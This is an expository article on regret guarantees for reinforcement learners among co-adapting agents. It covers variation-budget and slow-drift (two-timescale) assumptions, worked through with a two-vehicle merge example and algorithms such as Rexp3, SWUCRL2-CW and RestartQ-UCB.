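# Slow-drift and variation-budget assumptions for guarantees among co-adapting agents

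## Why one agent's learning breaks another agent's guarantee

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Much of the theory consists of guarantees, which are proofs that an algorithm with enough experience will do nearly as well as the best behaviour open to it. These proofs usually assume that the rules of the environment stay the same while the agent learns. That assumption fails when several agents learn in one environment, as in the advertising auctions and dynamic pricing that *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives as examples. The agents are co-adapting, meaning that each changes its behaviour in response to experience and so changes the environment the others are trying to learn. Slow-drift and variation-budget assumptions are attempts to restore a guarantee by limiting how fast, or how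 much in total, the other agents may change.

### From a fixed game to a changing environment

The usual model of a fixed environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected total reward, without initially knowing the rewards or the next-state probabilities.

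It can do this because the MDP's distribution of outcomes for each state and action stays fixed. The agent can therefore average the outcomes of repeated tries, and the error of the average shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries. Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard guarantee for an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Over T steps in total, the best achievable worst-case shortfall against the optimal policy grows in proportion to √(HSAT), apart from logarithmic factors.

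A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents, with rewards and next states that depend on everybody's actions. Suppose that all agents but one settle on policies and stick to them. For the remaining agent, the learner, their actions are then just one more source of chance. Write a for the learner's action, b for the combined action of the others, and μ(b | s) for the probability that the others choose b in state s. Averaging over b gives the next-state probabilities and rewards that the learner faces:

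P[μ](s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r[μ](s, a) = Σ over b of μ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

These define an ordinary single-agent MDP, called the induced MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states as a proposition that the optimal policy of the induced MDP is exactly a best response, meaning a policy that earns the learner as much as possible against those particular opponents. Some algorithms use this construction directly. The method in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), for example, fixes the opponents' strategy, absorbs it into the environment and solves the resulting single-agent problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that single-agent algorithms suffice if the opponents don't learn.

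Both formulas contain μ, so when another agent updates its policy, the learner's rewards and next-state probabilities change even though the game itself has not. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about returns. An agent's expected return can change when another agent updates, even if its own policy and the game's rules stay fixed. The learner's old observations came from an induced MDP that no longer exists, and the single-agent convergence proofs no longer apply. Losing the guarantee does not necessarily hurt performance. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, agents that ignore each other's learning may fail to converge outside a few special settings, but they can do well enough in practice.

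A learning agent also follows a fixed rule, its learning algorithm, and up to a point this helps. The proposition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* extends to opponents whose policies depend on a finite memory, because adding the memory's contents to the state produces a fixed MDP again. But the learner has to be able to see the memory. If it can't, it faces a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state stays hidden, and Murphy describes solving those exactly as wildly intractable. The memory of an opponent that runs on a neural network includes at least all its weights, which few learners will get to see.

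### Two vehicles at a merge

In a small numerical example, two automated vehicles meet repeatedly where two lanes merge. In each round the learner chooses Go or Wait, and the other vehicle yields with probability q. Go gives the learner a reward of 1 if the other vehicle yields and 0 if it doesn't. Wait gives 0.4 either way. There is only one state, so a policy is a probability of choosing Go, and q is all the learner needs to know about the other vehicle.

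The expected reward of Go is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so the best response is Go if q is above 0.4 and Wait if q is below 0.4.

The designers also limit the learner's expected safety cost to 0.1 per round, which makes the problem a constrained MDP (CMDP). Choosing Go when the other vehicle does not yield has a safety cost of 1. If the learner chooses Go with probability p, its expected cost is p(1 − q), so p can be at most min(1, 0.1/(1 − q)). At q = 0.9, the learner may choose Go every time. If q falls to 0.5, it may choose Go with probability at most 0.2, even though Go still has a higher expected reward than Wait.

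This example leaves the safety limit aside and lets the other vehicle learn too. The learner estimates q as the share of all past rounds in which the other vehicle yielded, and plays the best response to that estimate. For the first 1,000 rounds q is 0.9, and the learner correctly plays Go. By then its estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, which is very precise by ordinary statistical standards. Then the other vehicle updates its policy and q drops to 0.1. Go now earns 0.1 a round and Wait would earn 0.4, but the old data keep the learner's estimate of q too high for it to switch. After another 1,000 rounds the estimate has fallen only to 0.5, and it needs about 1,667 rounds from the change to reach 0.4. Over the 2,000 rounds the learner loses 300 in reward, or 0.15 a round. The loss per round is the same in a longer run if the change still comes halfway through, so over two million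 rounds the learner loses 300,000.

Slow change can also hurt a learner that never discards old observations. If q falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.1 over a run of, say, two million rounds, it changes by less than one millionth each round. The average over the past lags behind q and ends at 0.5, so the learner keeps going throughout, even though Wait becomes the better choice once q drops below 0.4, five eighths of the way through. The loss averages about 0.056 a round, however long the run is.

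### Three kinds of regret

How badly that learner did depends on the benchmark. Regret is the reward the learner missed relative to a benchmark, summed over a horizon of T episodes (at the merge, each round is an episode). V(π, μ) is the expected reward of one episode when the learner uses policy π and the others use μ, and πₜ and μₜ are the policies they used in episode t.

External regret, which some authors call static regret, compares the learner with the best single policy, played in every episode against the others' behaviour as it occurred:

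External regret = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, μₜ) − V(πₜ, μₜ)]

In the run with the sudden drop, going every time earns an average of 0.5 a round and waiting every time earns 0.4. The averaging learner went every time, so its external regret is zero, even though the vehicle made the wrong choice for half the run.

Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode's own induced MDP:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ [max over π of V(π, μₜ) − V(πₜ, μₜ)]

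This benchmark goes while q is 0.9 and waits once q is 0.1, so it earns 0.65 a round. The learner's dynamic regret is 0.15T. Dynamic regret is never smaller than external regret, as *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) notes, because a benchmark that can change policy every episode does at least as well as one that must keep a single policy. The two regrets are equal when the same policy is best in every episode, as in a fixed MDP.

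A regret of 0.15T is linear, so the learner loses as much per round after a million rounds as after a thousand. Theorists want sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. Regret of √T, for example, averages 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Mao and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ortner and colleagues, warn that a standard algorithm for fixed MDPs might incur linear regret once the environment changes. They describe the difficulty as a trade-off between remembering and forgetting, since old data mislead the learner, but discarding too much data leaves it with too little to estimate well.

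External and dynamic regret both take the others' behaviour as given, which makes sense for changes in the weather but less sense when the others are responding to the learner. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish the multi-agent problem from the single-agent one, where the environment itself causes the change. In another version of the merge example, the other vehicle yields with probability 0.9 if the learner went in the previous round, and with probability 0.1 if the learner had waited or if it is the first round. A learner that always waits faces q = 0.1 in every round, and waiting is the best response to that, so its external and dynamic regret are both zero. Yet if it had gone every time, it would have earned 0.9 a round from the second round on, instead of 0.4.

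Policy regret counts this. Write fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ) for the policy with which the others answer the learner's policies up to episode t. The definition, in the form that Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, give for Markov games, is:

Policy regret = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ))]

The benchmark is what the best fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the start and the others had responded to it. For the vehicle that always waits, policy regret is about 0.5T. The other vehicle remembers only the learner's last action, which the learner also knows, so including that action in the state makes the problem a fixed two-state MDP. Its optimal policy is to go, which loses 0.3 once and gains 0.5 in every later round. Nguyen-Tang and Arora are concerned with larger cases, such as a government that learns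 to set taxes while its citizens move house in response.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains why external regret loses its meaning in such cases. The external-regret benchmark assumes that the learner could play different actions while the opponent still reacted to the ones it actually took, which is impossible. An algorithm can then score well by provoking the opponent into responses that make every alternative look bad, as the waiting vehicle does by accident. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that in some settings any play that does well by external regret must do poorly by policy regret, and vice versa. The conflict disappears when the opponent is self-interested and uses a suitable learning algorithm.

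Policy regret depends on how opponents would have responded if the learner had played differently, so the learner needs a way to find out those responses. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) provides one by considering only opponents that respond according to a fixed rule based on the learner's last m policies. A learner that keeps the same policy for m episodes then sees the response settle.

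### Two assumptions and four views

The variation-budget assumption is that the total change in the learner's rewards and next-state probabilities over the horizon stays below some ceiling, called the variation budget. The slow-drift assumption is that the other agents learn so much more slowly than the learner that it can nearly finish adapting to their current behavior before that behavior changes noticeably.

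Neither condition follows from the definition of a Markov game, so researchers have to assume it or justify it from how the agents learn. Neither condition is a guarantee by itself, because it helps only an algorithm that uses it. In the run where q dropped once from 0.9 to 0.1, the total change was 0.8 regardless of the run's length. That is a very small budget for two million rounds, but the averaging learner still lost 0.15 a round.

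Researchers treat the other agents in four broad ways. Some regard them as a drifting environment and set a budget that limits the total drift. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) sets out this approach for the simpler problem of choosing among options whose average payoffs shift. Others give the agents unequal step sizes, so that the slower learner is almost fixed relative to the faster one. A third group, which includes Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, models the other agents as reacting to the history of play. The fourth approach assumes nothing about the opponent's speed, so its guarantees must hold against any sequence of behaviour.

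## The case for treating other learners as a drifting environment

A learner that treats the other agents as a drifting environment needs only a limit on how much its own rewards and next-state probabilities change in total, not a theory of what the others want or how they learn. That suits many markets, where a participant rarely knows who its rivals are, let alone which algorithms they run. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) gives the example of a company that sells used cars to dealers at daily auctions. The dealers' bids depend on what the company lists and on customer demand, depreciation and competition among the dealers. The company can't predict the last three, so the model treats them as outside change.

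*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) introduced the variation budget for a decision maker trying to minimise a cost function that shifts over time. Most earlier work assumed that the function never changed, while a separate literature let an adversary change it in the worst possible way at any moment, in reaction to the decision maker's choices. Besbes and colleagues thought the adversarial model too pessimistic for most applications. Their budget limits the total change in the function but allows any pattern of change, and they measured performance by dynamic regret instead of the external regret used in the adversarial literature. They proved that sublinear dynamic regret is impossible if the budget grows in proportion to the horizon, and achievable if it grows more slowly.

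A year later the same three authors applied the budget to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* illustrates the budget's flexibility with two runs that each have a budget of 3. In one, the average payoffs of two options rise and fall smoothly over the whole horizon. In the other, they swing similarly during the first third and then stay constant. Earlier bandit work had mostly limited the number of changes instead, which suits sudden shifts but not gradual ones. At the merge, the even decline in q over two million rounds uses 0.8 of the budget, the same as the single drop. Counting changes instead would give one for the drop and about two million for the decline.

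### What the budget counts

In an MDP the next-state probabilities can drift as well as the rewards, so the budget has to cover both. Mao and colleagues consider M episodes of H steps each, which makes T = MH steps in total. Write r[m, h] and P[m, h] for the rewards and next-state probabilities at step h of episode m. The budget is then the sum of two parts:

Δr = Σ over m and h of max over s, a of | r[m+1, h](s, a) − r[m, h](s, a) |

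Δp = Σ over m and h of max over s, a of Σ over s′ of | P[m+1, h](s′ | s, a) − P[m, h](s′ | s, a) |

Δ = Δr + Δp

The sums compare each step with the same step of the next episode. An opponent can therefore play the start of an episode quite differently from the end without using any of the budget, as long as it repeats the same pattern in every episode. The maximum is less convenient, because a change counts in full even if it affects only a state that the learner never visits.

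Returning to an old policy also adds as much to the variation budget as adopting a new one. If q alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 every 1,000 rounds, the budget for a million rounds is about 800, although the learner faces only two environments.

### Deriving the two-thirds rate

Suppose a bandit learner discards all its data every W rounds and starts again. Its dynamic regret in each block has two sources.

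One source of regret is relearning in each block. Algorithms from the adversarial literature guarantee external regret of about √W over a block of W rounds, even if the payoffs change during the block. With T/W blocks, relearning adds about T/√W to the total regret.

The other source of loss is stale data, because the best single option for a whole block may not be the best in every round. Let V be the total drift within the block. If another option were ahead of the block's best option by more than 2V in any round, it would be ahead in every round, since neither payoff can move by more than V, and it would therefore be the block's best option itself. So the block's best option is never more than 2V behind, and the loss over the block is at most 2VW. The drifts of all the blocks add up to at most Δ, so stale data add at most 2WΔ to the total loss.

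With constants dropped, the dynamic regret is therefore at most about

T/√W + WΔ

Short blocks make the first term large and long blocks the second. The two are equal at W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), where each comes to Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a million rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and constants still dropped, this gives:

| Budget Δ | Block length W | Regret | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
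| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The bound in the last row guarantees nothing, since no learner can lose more than 1 per round. In a fixed environment, the corresponding loss would be √T in total, or 0.001 per round.

Dividing the regret by T gives (Δ/T)^(1/3), so the average loss per round is the cube root of the average drift per round. Even an average drift of one thousandth per round produces an average loss of a tenth of the payoff range. If the drift continues at that pace, a longer run doesn't reduce this loss.

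It does help if Δ grows more slowly than T. When Δ = T^β, with β between 0 and 1, the regret is of order T^((2+β)/3). Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds in a fixed environment, eight times with a constant budget, and 64 times with a budget that grows like √T.

For the merge, where Δ is 0.8, the formula gives a loss of about 15,000 over two million rounds. The learner that averaged all its past data lost 300,000 when the drop came halfway. With constants included, the bound that *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* proves is about 13 times larger for two options. The guarantee for the merge is then about 195,000, still less than the averaging learner lost. But for Δ = 1,000 over a million rounds, the bound exceeds a million, so the second row of the table, like the third, gives no useful guarantee until the horizon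 gets longer.

The algorithm behind that bound, Rexp3, restarts an older algorithm called Exp3 at the start of each block. Exp3 keeps a weight for each option and mostly picks options in proportion to their weights, with a small chance of picking uniformly at random. After each payoff, it raises the chosen option's weight, by more if the option was unlikely to be picked, to make up for trying it less often.

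In simulations with two options, 20,000 repetitions and horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, the regret of Rexp3 grew like T to the power 0.70 under a constant budget, compared with a predicted 0.67. The fit was looser with larger budgets. At β = 0.5 the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83, and it exceeded the prediction at every value of β tested. The paper presents these results as support for the theory. They are consistent with it because it describes growth over long horizons, but a learner with a few tens of thousands of rounds shouldn't count on the predicted rate.

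Instead of restarting, a learner can forget old data by using only a sliding window of recent data or by giving older data gradually less weight. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that both methods also achieve the best possible order of regret in bandits.

### Why no bandit algorithm can do better

The lower bound comes from an environment that divides the horizon into blocks of W rounds, each just too short for the learner to find the best option. In each block, one option, drawn at random, has an average reward of 1/2 + ε, and all the others average 1/2. The draws are independent, so nothing learned in one block helps in the next.

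A learner needs about 1/ε² observations to tell a payoff of 1/2 + ε from one of 1/2. With ε = 1/√W, finding the good option takes the whole block of W rounds, so the learner loses about ε per round, which is √W per block and T/√W in total. The changes between blocks use up ε × T/W = T/W^(3/2) of the budget Δ. The shortest blocks that the budget allows therefore have length (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the loss is again Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a million rounds and Δ = 1, there are 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the good option is better by only 0.01.

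The environment in this proof doesn't react to the learner, so the regret comes from drift alone. But the proof relies on a specific pattern of drift, made up of many small changes placed where they do the most harm. If the learner knows that the best option will change only a fixed number of times, however long the run, algorithms designed for that case achieve regret of order √T. A variation budget doesn't account for this structure, so it gives a larger regret bound than necessary for an opponent that changes policy once.

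### When an average describes an environment that never existed

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, extended the variation budget from bandits to MDPs. They consider one long run of T steps rather than separate episodes. The difficulty of such an MDP depends on its diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The diameter matters because a learner must reach a state before it can study the actions available there.

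The obvious approach is to copy what works in bandits. The learner estimates rewards and next-state probabilities from the last W steps and builds a confidence region around the estimates, which is a set of values consistent with the data. It then picks the most favourable MDP in the region and follows the best policy for that MDP. Most of these algorithms share this principle, called optimism. The learner either earns a lot because the favourable guess is right or collects the data that correct it.

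Cheung and colleagues showed that this can fail when the environment has states. Their counterexample works like two rooms joined by two doors, where another agent keeps one door locked. That agent locks door 1 in the first and third quarters of the window and door 2 in the second and fourth. The learner could always cross in one step through the open door, so the true diameter is always 1.

Suppose the learner's policy for the first half of the window is to try door 1 from room 1 and door 2 from room 2. It spends the first quarter pushing at door 1, which is locked. When the lock moves, it passes through door 1 into room 2 and spends the second quarter pushing at door 2, which is now locked. Halfway through the window, it changes its policy to door 1 from room 2 and door 2 from room 1, and the same thing happens in the other direction, from room 2 to room 1.

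In a window of 4,000 steps, the learner has tried door 1 from room 1 1,001 times and got through once, and has tried door 2 999 times and never got through. The figures for room 2 are the same. Judging by these counts, crossing takes about a thousand steps, and the estimate gets worse in proportion to the window's length. The other agent has moved the lock only three times, which uses 6 units of the variation budget.

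Each observation is correct, but the learner gathered them at different times under different policies, so averaging them produces an MDP that never existed, in which both doors are almost always locked. Ordinary optimism doesn't help enough, because even the most favourable MDP in the confidence region has a diameter that grows roughly with the square root of the window length, and the regret guarantee worsens as that diameter grows. Bandit learners don't have this problem because every option is available in every round.

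Widening the confidence region for the next-state probabilities by an extra amount η fixes this. With η = 0.1, the optimistic MDP can give every door at least a 5 per cent chance of opening, whatever the data, so crossing takes at most 20 tries on average. Cheung and colleagues call this confidence widening, and their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, combines it with a sliding window. The algorithm computes a new policy at the end of each window, or earlier if its count of tries for some state and action has doubled.

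The proof considers two cases each time the algorithm computes a policy. If the widened region contains the current next-state probabilities, the optimistic MDP is no harder to travel through than the real one, and the usual argument for optimism works. The extra optimism costs about η a step, or Tη in total. If the region doesn't contain them, the environment must have drifted by more than η within the recent window. That can happen only about Δ/η times before the budget runs out, at a cost of up to W steps each time. Together with the cost of relearning, and with the factors for states, actions and diameter left out, the regret is about

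T/√W + Tη + ΔW/η

The last two terms are equal at η = √(ΔW/T). Setting them equal to the first term gives W = √(T/Δ) and regret of order Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4). At T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 1, the regret is about 0.03 per step, compared with 0.01 in the bandit case.

The slower rate probably comes from the algorithm more than from the problem. Ortner and colleagues had already reached T^(2/3) for such MDPs, though their method needs to know in advance how much drift will fall in each interval, whereas SWUCRL2-CW needs only the total. The longer 2019 paper shows that a learner can do without widening if, for every pair of states, some action has at least a fixed minimum chance of leading from one to the other throughout the run. This condition holds in the paper's stock control problem. It fails in the two-room example because neither door stays open.

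### How RestartQ-UCB works

Mao and colleagues' algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, avoids the misleading average by learning Q-values instead of estimating next-state probabilities. The Q-value of an action in a given state at a given step is the total reward the learner can expect over the rest of the episode if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

The algorithm divides the run into epochs, which correspond to the blocks in the bandit derivation. At the start of each epoch, it erases everything and sets every Q-value to the highest total reward still possible, which is H at the first step of an episode and 1 at the last. It then always takes the action with the highest Q-value. An untried action keeps its high initial value, so the learner soon tries it.

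Within an epoch, the algorithm groups the visits to each combination of state, action and step into stages. The first stage lasts H visits and each later one is longer by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. At the end of a stage it computes a new Q-value from that stage's data alone, and keeps the new value only if it's lower than the old one. The new value is the sum of:

- the average reward observed in the stage;
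- the average estimated value of the states that followed;
- a bonus of about H/√n for chance error, where n is the number of visits in the stage;
- an extra bonus for drift.

The extra bonus is 2(Δr + HΔp), where Δr and Δp count only the drift within the epoch. Mao and colleagues prove that the true optimal Q-value of any action can't change by more than Δr + HΔp during an epoch. Δp is multiplied by H because landing in a different next state can affect the reward at every remaining step. With both bonuses, the estimated Q-values stay above the true ones with high probability even as the environment changes, which the argument for optimism requires.

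In practice, the learner wouldn't know how much drift occurs in each epoch. But the drift bonus adds the same amount to every estimate in an epoch, so it never affects which action looks best. Mao and colleagues drop the bonus and show that the estimates then fall short of the true values by a limited amount, which leaves the order of the regret unchanged. The algorithm still needs the total drift Δ to set the number of epochs, and handling an unknown Δ is a separate problem.

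With S states and A actions, the basic version has a dynamic regret of order (SAΔ)^(1/3)H^(5/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. A refined version reduces H^(5/3) to H by basing its bonus on the variance observed in the data and first learning a rough reference value for each state, so that it only has to estimate the smaller difference from that reference. Regret can't exceed T, so even with constants and logarithms dropped, the refined bound is informative only once T exceeds SAΔH³. For 100 states, 10 actions, episodes of 20 steps and a variation budget of 10, that is 80 million steps.

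Mao and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a simulated combination lock, a task designed so that poor exploration earns little reward, and averaged the results over 30 runs. When the task changed abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as an algorithm that restarted but explored only by taking random actions. So both the restarts and the optimistic exploration contributed. However, the changes were built into the task, and no second agent was learning at the same time.

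They also argue that methods like theirs suit agents that can't see each other's actions, because estimating next-state probabilities requires knowing what every agent did. That is true for the whole Markov game, but a learner that only wants its induced MDP can estimate it from its own actions and the states that follow, as SWUCRL2-CW does. The two rooms give a better reason to avoid such estimates.

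The lower bound for MDPs follows the bandit construction. Mao and colleagues divide the run into segments, make each segment a fixed MDP that is hard to learn, and change the next-state probabilities between segments so that what an algorithm learned in one doesn't help in the next. Any algorithm's worst-case dynamic regret is then at least of order (SAΔ)^(1/3)H^(2/3)T^(2/3). The upper bound differs only in its dependence on the episode length H, which makes it larger by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2.7 for episodes of 20 steps and 10 for episodes of 1,000. Mao and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is too weak. Their construction uses the same dynamics at every step of an episode, and they suggest that letting the dynamics differ between steps might close the gap.

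RestartQ-UCB and SWUCRL2-CW both keep separate estimates for each state and action, which becomes impractical when there are very many states. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, instead assume that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in a known list of features, and they give old data exponentially less weight. Their regret is of order Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4), where T counts episodes. They also found an error in one paper's analysis of a linear bandit algorithm. Three later papers had repeated the error, and all four had claimed a T^(2/3) rate. In the corrected proof for a sliding window of length W, the term for stale data is larger by a factor of about √W. Balancing that term, W^(3/2)Δ, against T/√W again gives T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3).

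*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach beyond linear models. Its bound scales better with the number of features and the episode length than those of earlier methods for linear MDPs, but slightly worse with the average drift, so Feng, Yin and colleagues recommend their algorithm for environments that change little.

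### From another agent's policy to the budget

None of these theorems mentions other agents' policies, only the rewards and probabilities that the learner faces. The link comes from the formula for the induced MDP, which averages over the others' actions b with weights μ(b | s). Suppose the others change their policy from μ to ν. The new next-state probabilities average the same quantities P(s′ | s, a, b) with different weights, so they can't change by more than the weights do:

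Σ over s′ of | P[μ](s′ | s, a) − P[ν](s′ | s, a) | ≤ Σ over b of | μ(b | s) − ν(b | s) |

For rewards between 0 and 1, the change is at most half of the sum on the right. At the merge, when q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the probabilities of yielding and not yielding each change by 0.8, so the sum is 1.6. The expected reward of Go falls by 0.8, exactly half of that sum.

The path length of the others' policy, written C here, is the largest such sum over all states, added up over steps and episodes. Δp is at most C and Δr is at most C/2, so Δ is at most 1.5C. Any limit on the path length therefore also gives a variation budget, and a path length of order T^β gives the learner regret of order T^((2+β)/3). If several other agents choose their actions independently, their joint path length is at most the sum of their individual ones. For policies that don't randomise, it's enough to count how often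 the action changes for some state and step, because each change adds at most 2 to the path length. Mao and colleagues use such a count in a theorem about a partner on the same team.

An opponent whose policy moves by at most 1/√t in round t has a path length of no more than 2,000 over a million rounds. The variation budget is then at most 3,000, and the average loss is about 0.14 a round with constants dropped. If the opponent instead moves by 0.01 every round, the budget can reach 15,000 and the average loss is about 0.25 a round, which does not fall as the run gets longer.

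An opponent's path length can greatly overstate how much the learner's environment changes. An opponent that keeps switching between two actions with the same effect on the learner has a long path, but the induced MDP doesn't change.

The inequality holds whatever makes the others change, but the regret theorems are stricter. Cheung and colleagues assume that rewards and next-state probabilities vary independently of the learner's policy, while Feng and colleagues let the rewards of each episode depend on what happened in earlier ones. Independence is hard to defend among co-adapting agents, because the others learn from what the learner does. The budget then depends partly on the learner's algorithm. Each restart makes the learner explore again, the others may adapt to that exploration, and their adaptation adds to the Δ that the designer used to choose how often to restart.

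## The case for letting one agent learn much faster than the other

A drift budget is hard to set when the other agents' drift depends on what the learner does. Two-timescale learning allows for that dependence, as long as one agent changes its policy in much smaller steps than the other. The slower agent then faces an opponent that has nearly finished adapting to its current policy.

The mathematics comes from two-timescale stochastic approximation, a method for finding two unknown quantities from noisy observations when each depends on the other. V. S. Borkar's textbook *Stochastic Approximation* is a common reference. The analysis studies one changing quantity at a time. It first treats the slow quantity as fixed and shows that the fast one settles at a value that depends on it. It then substitutes that value into the slow quantity's update and studies the slow quantity alone.

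### How far the fast agent lags behind

Write y for the slow agent's policy, x for the fast agent's policy and H(y) for the fast agent's best response to y. The step sizes are η_s for the slow agent and η_f for the fast one. In each step the fast agent closes a fraction η_f of the gap between x and H(y). The slow agent meanwhile moves by at most Gη_s, where G is the longest move it could make with a step size of 1. If H(y) moves at most L times as far as y does, the fast agent's target moves by at most LGη_s, so

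next gap ≤ (1 − η_f) × gap + LGη_s

The gap stops shrinking once the part that the fast agent closes, η_f × gap, is no bigger than the part that the slow agent adds. The lag therefore settles at or below

LGη_s / η_f

With L = G = 1 and step sizes of 0.1 and 0.001, the bound on the lag is 0.01, and the fast agent has less than 1 per cent of its initial gap left after 44 steps. With equal step sizes, whether both are 0.1 or both are 0.001, the bound is 1, which is uninformative for a probability because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A slow opponent therefore helps a learner only if the learner is faster than the opponent.

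In the merge example, suppose q falls by 0.001 a round and the learner moves its estimate of q a tenth of the way towards each new observation. The estimate is then on average 0.01 above q, so the learner stops going about 10 rounds after q falls below 0.4. The learner that averaged all its past data never stopped going, even though q fell 2,500 times more slowly in its case.

This calculation leaves out random noise. Each observation at the merge is only a yes or a no, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of up to 0.11, far more than the lag. Smaller steps average over more observations, but then the opponent also has to slow down to keep the lag small. Ignoring constants, reducing both the noise and the lag to about ε requires η_f to be about ε² and η_s about ε³. The slow agent then needs about 1/ε³ steps to change its behavior substantially, which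 is a million for ε = 0.01.

That matches the known rate for the general method. According to Doan (2024), in *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, step sizes that shrink like 1/k^(2/3) and 1/k over k steps give a mean squared error of order 1/k^(2/3). The ratio of the step sizes goes to zero, so the lag eventually disappears, but it remains with constant step sizes. Doan's variant averages the noisy observations first and reaches 1/k, which cuts the million steps to about 10,000. The proof requires each update to pull its variable towards the solution at least in proportion to the distance. Doan warns that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to zero-sum Markov games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

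At the merge, the best response jumps from always waiting to always going at q = 0.4, so no finite L exists. The learner can smooth its response by going with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(q − 0.4)/τ)), which gives L = 1/(4τ). For τ = 0.01, L is 25 and the lag bound rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so a sharper response needs a slower opponent to keep the same bound. Measuring the lag in lost reward instead of distance between policies also avoids the problem. Choosing the wrong action while q is within 0.01 of the threshold loses at most 0.01 reward per round, however sharply the best response changes.

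### A slow player against a fast one

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, use that second approach. They study two-player zero-sum Markov games in which each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the other's actions. They seek a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also maximizes its player's worst-case expected reward.

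Both players use a policy gradient method. After each episode, a player shifts the probabilities of the actions it took, and the direction and size of the shift depend on the total reward. Each player also has a small probability of picking an action uniformly at random, which keeps the gradient estimates from becoming too noisy.

For accuracy ε, the slow player uses a step size of order ε^10.5 and explores with probability of order ε. The fast player uses a step size of order ε^6 and explores with probability of order ε². At ε = 0.1, with the factors for the size of the game left out, the slow player's steps are about 32,000 times smaller. The number of episodes is of order

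max(A, B)^10.75 × S^1.25 × C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 × ζ^48.5)

A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, S is the number of states, and ζ is the smallest chance that the game ends at any step. C is large if best responses lead to states where episodes seldom start.

For ε = 0.1, the accuracy term comes to about 3 trillion episodes. If the game has an even chance of ending at each step, the term for ζ multiplies that by 400 trillion. Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to optimise these exponents and say that they can almost certainly be improved. Exponents in this field tend to come down. For example, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) lists successive bounds of 1/ε^8, 1/ε^5 and 1/ε^4 for one family of methods that learn from payoffs alone in zero-sum games with a single state. The theorem therefore shows that the number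 of episodes needed is polynomial, but its bound isn't a suitable estimate for planning a training run.

The guarantee covers only the slow player. If the opponent responded as damagingly as possible to each policy the slow player used during the run, the slow player's average result would be within ε of the best achievable worst case. A policy picked at random from the run is therefore good in expectation, but the last one may not be.

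The fast player gets no such guarantee, because a best response can be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if the slow player chooses rock slightly too often, the best response is to play paper every time, which always loses to scissors. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that running the algorithm again with the roles swapped gives a good policy for the other player, but doubles the training.

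The proof treats the slow player as approximately running gradient descent on its own worst-case loss. This works because the fast player nearly best-responds, which keeps the slow player's gradient close to the gradient of that loss. The loss isn't convex, so descent could get stuck at a poor policy. Daskalakis and colleagues rule this out by proving that, against a fixed opponent, a policy that gradient steps can barely improve is already close to a best response, apart from a small error due to exploration. The worst-case loss also has kinks where the opponent's best response switches, so they work with a smoothed version of it.

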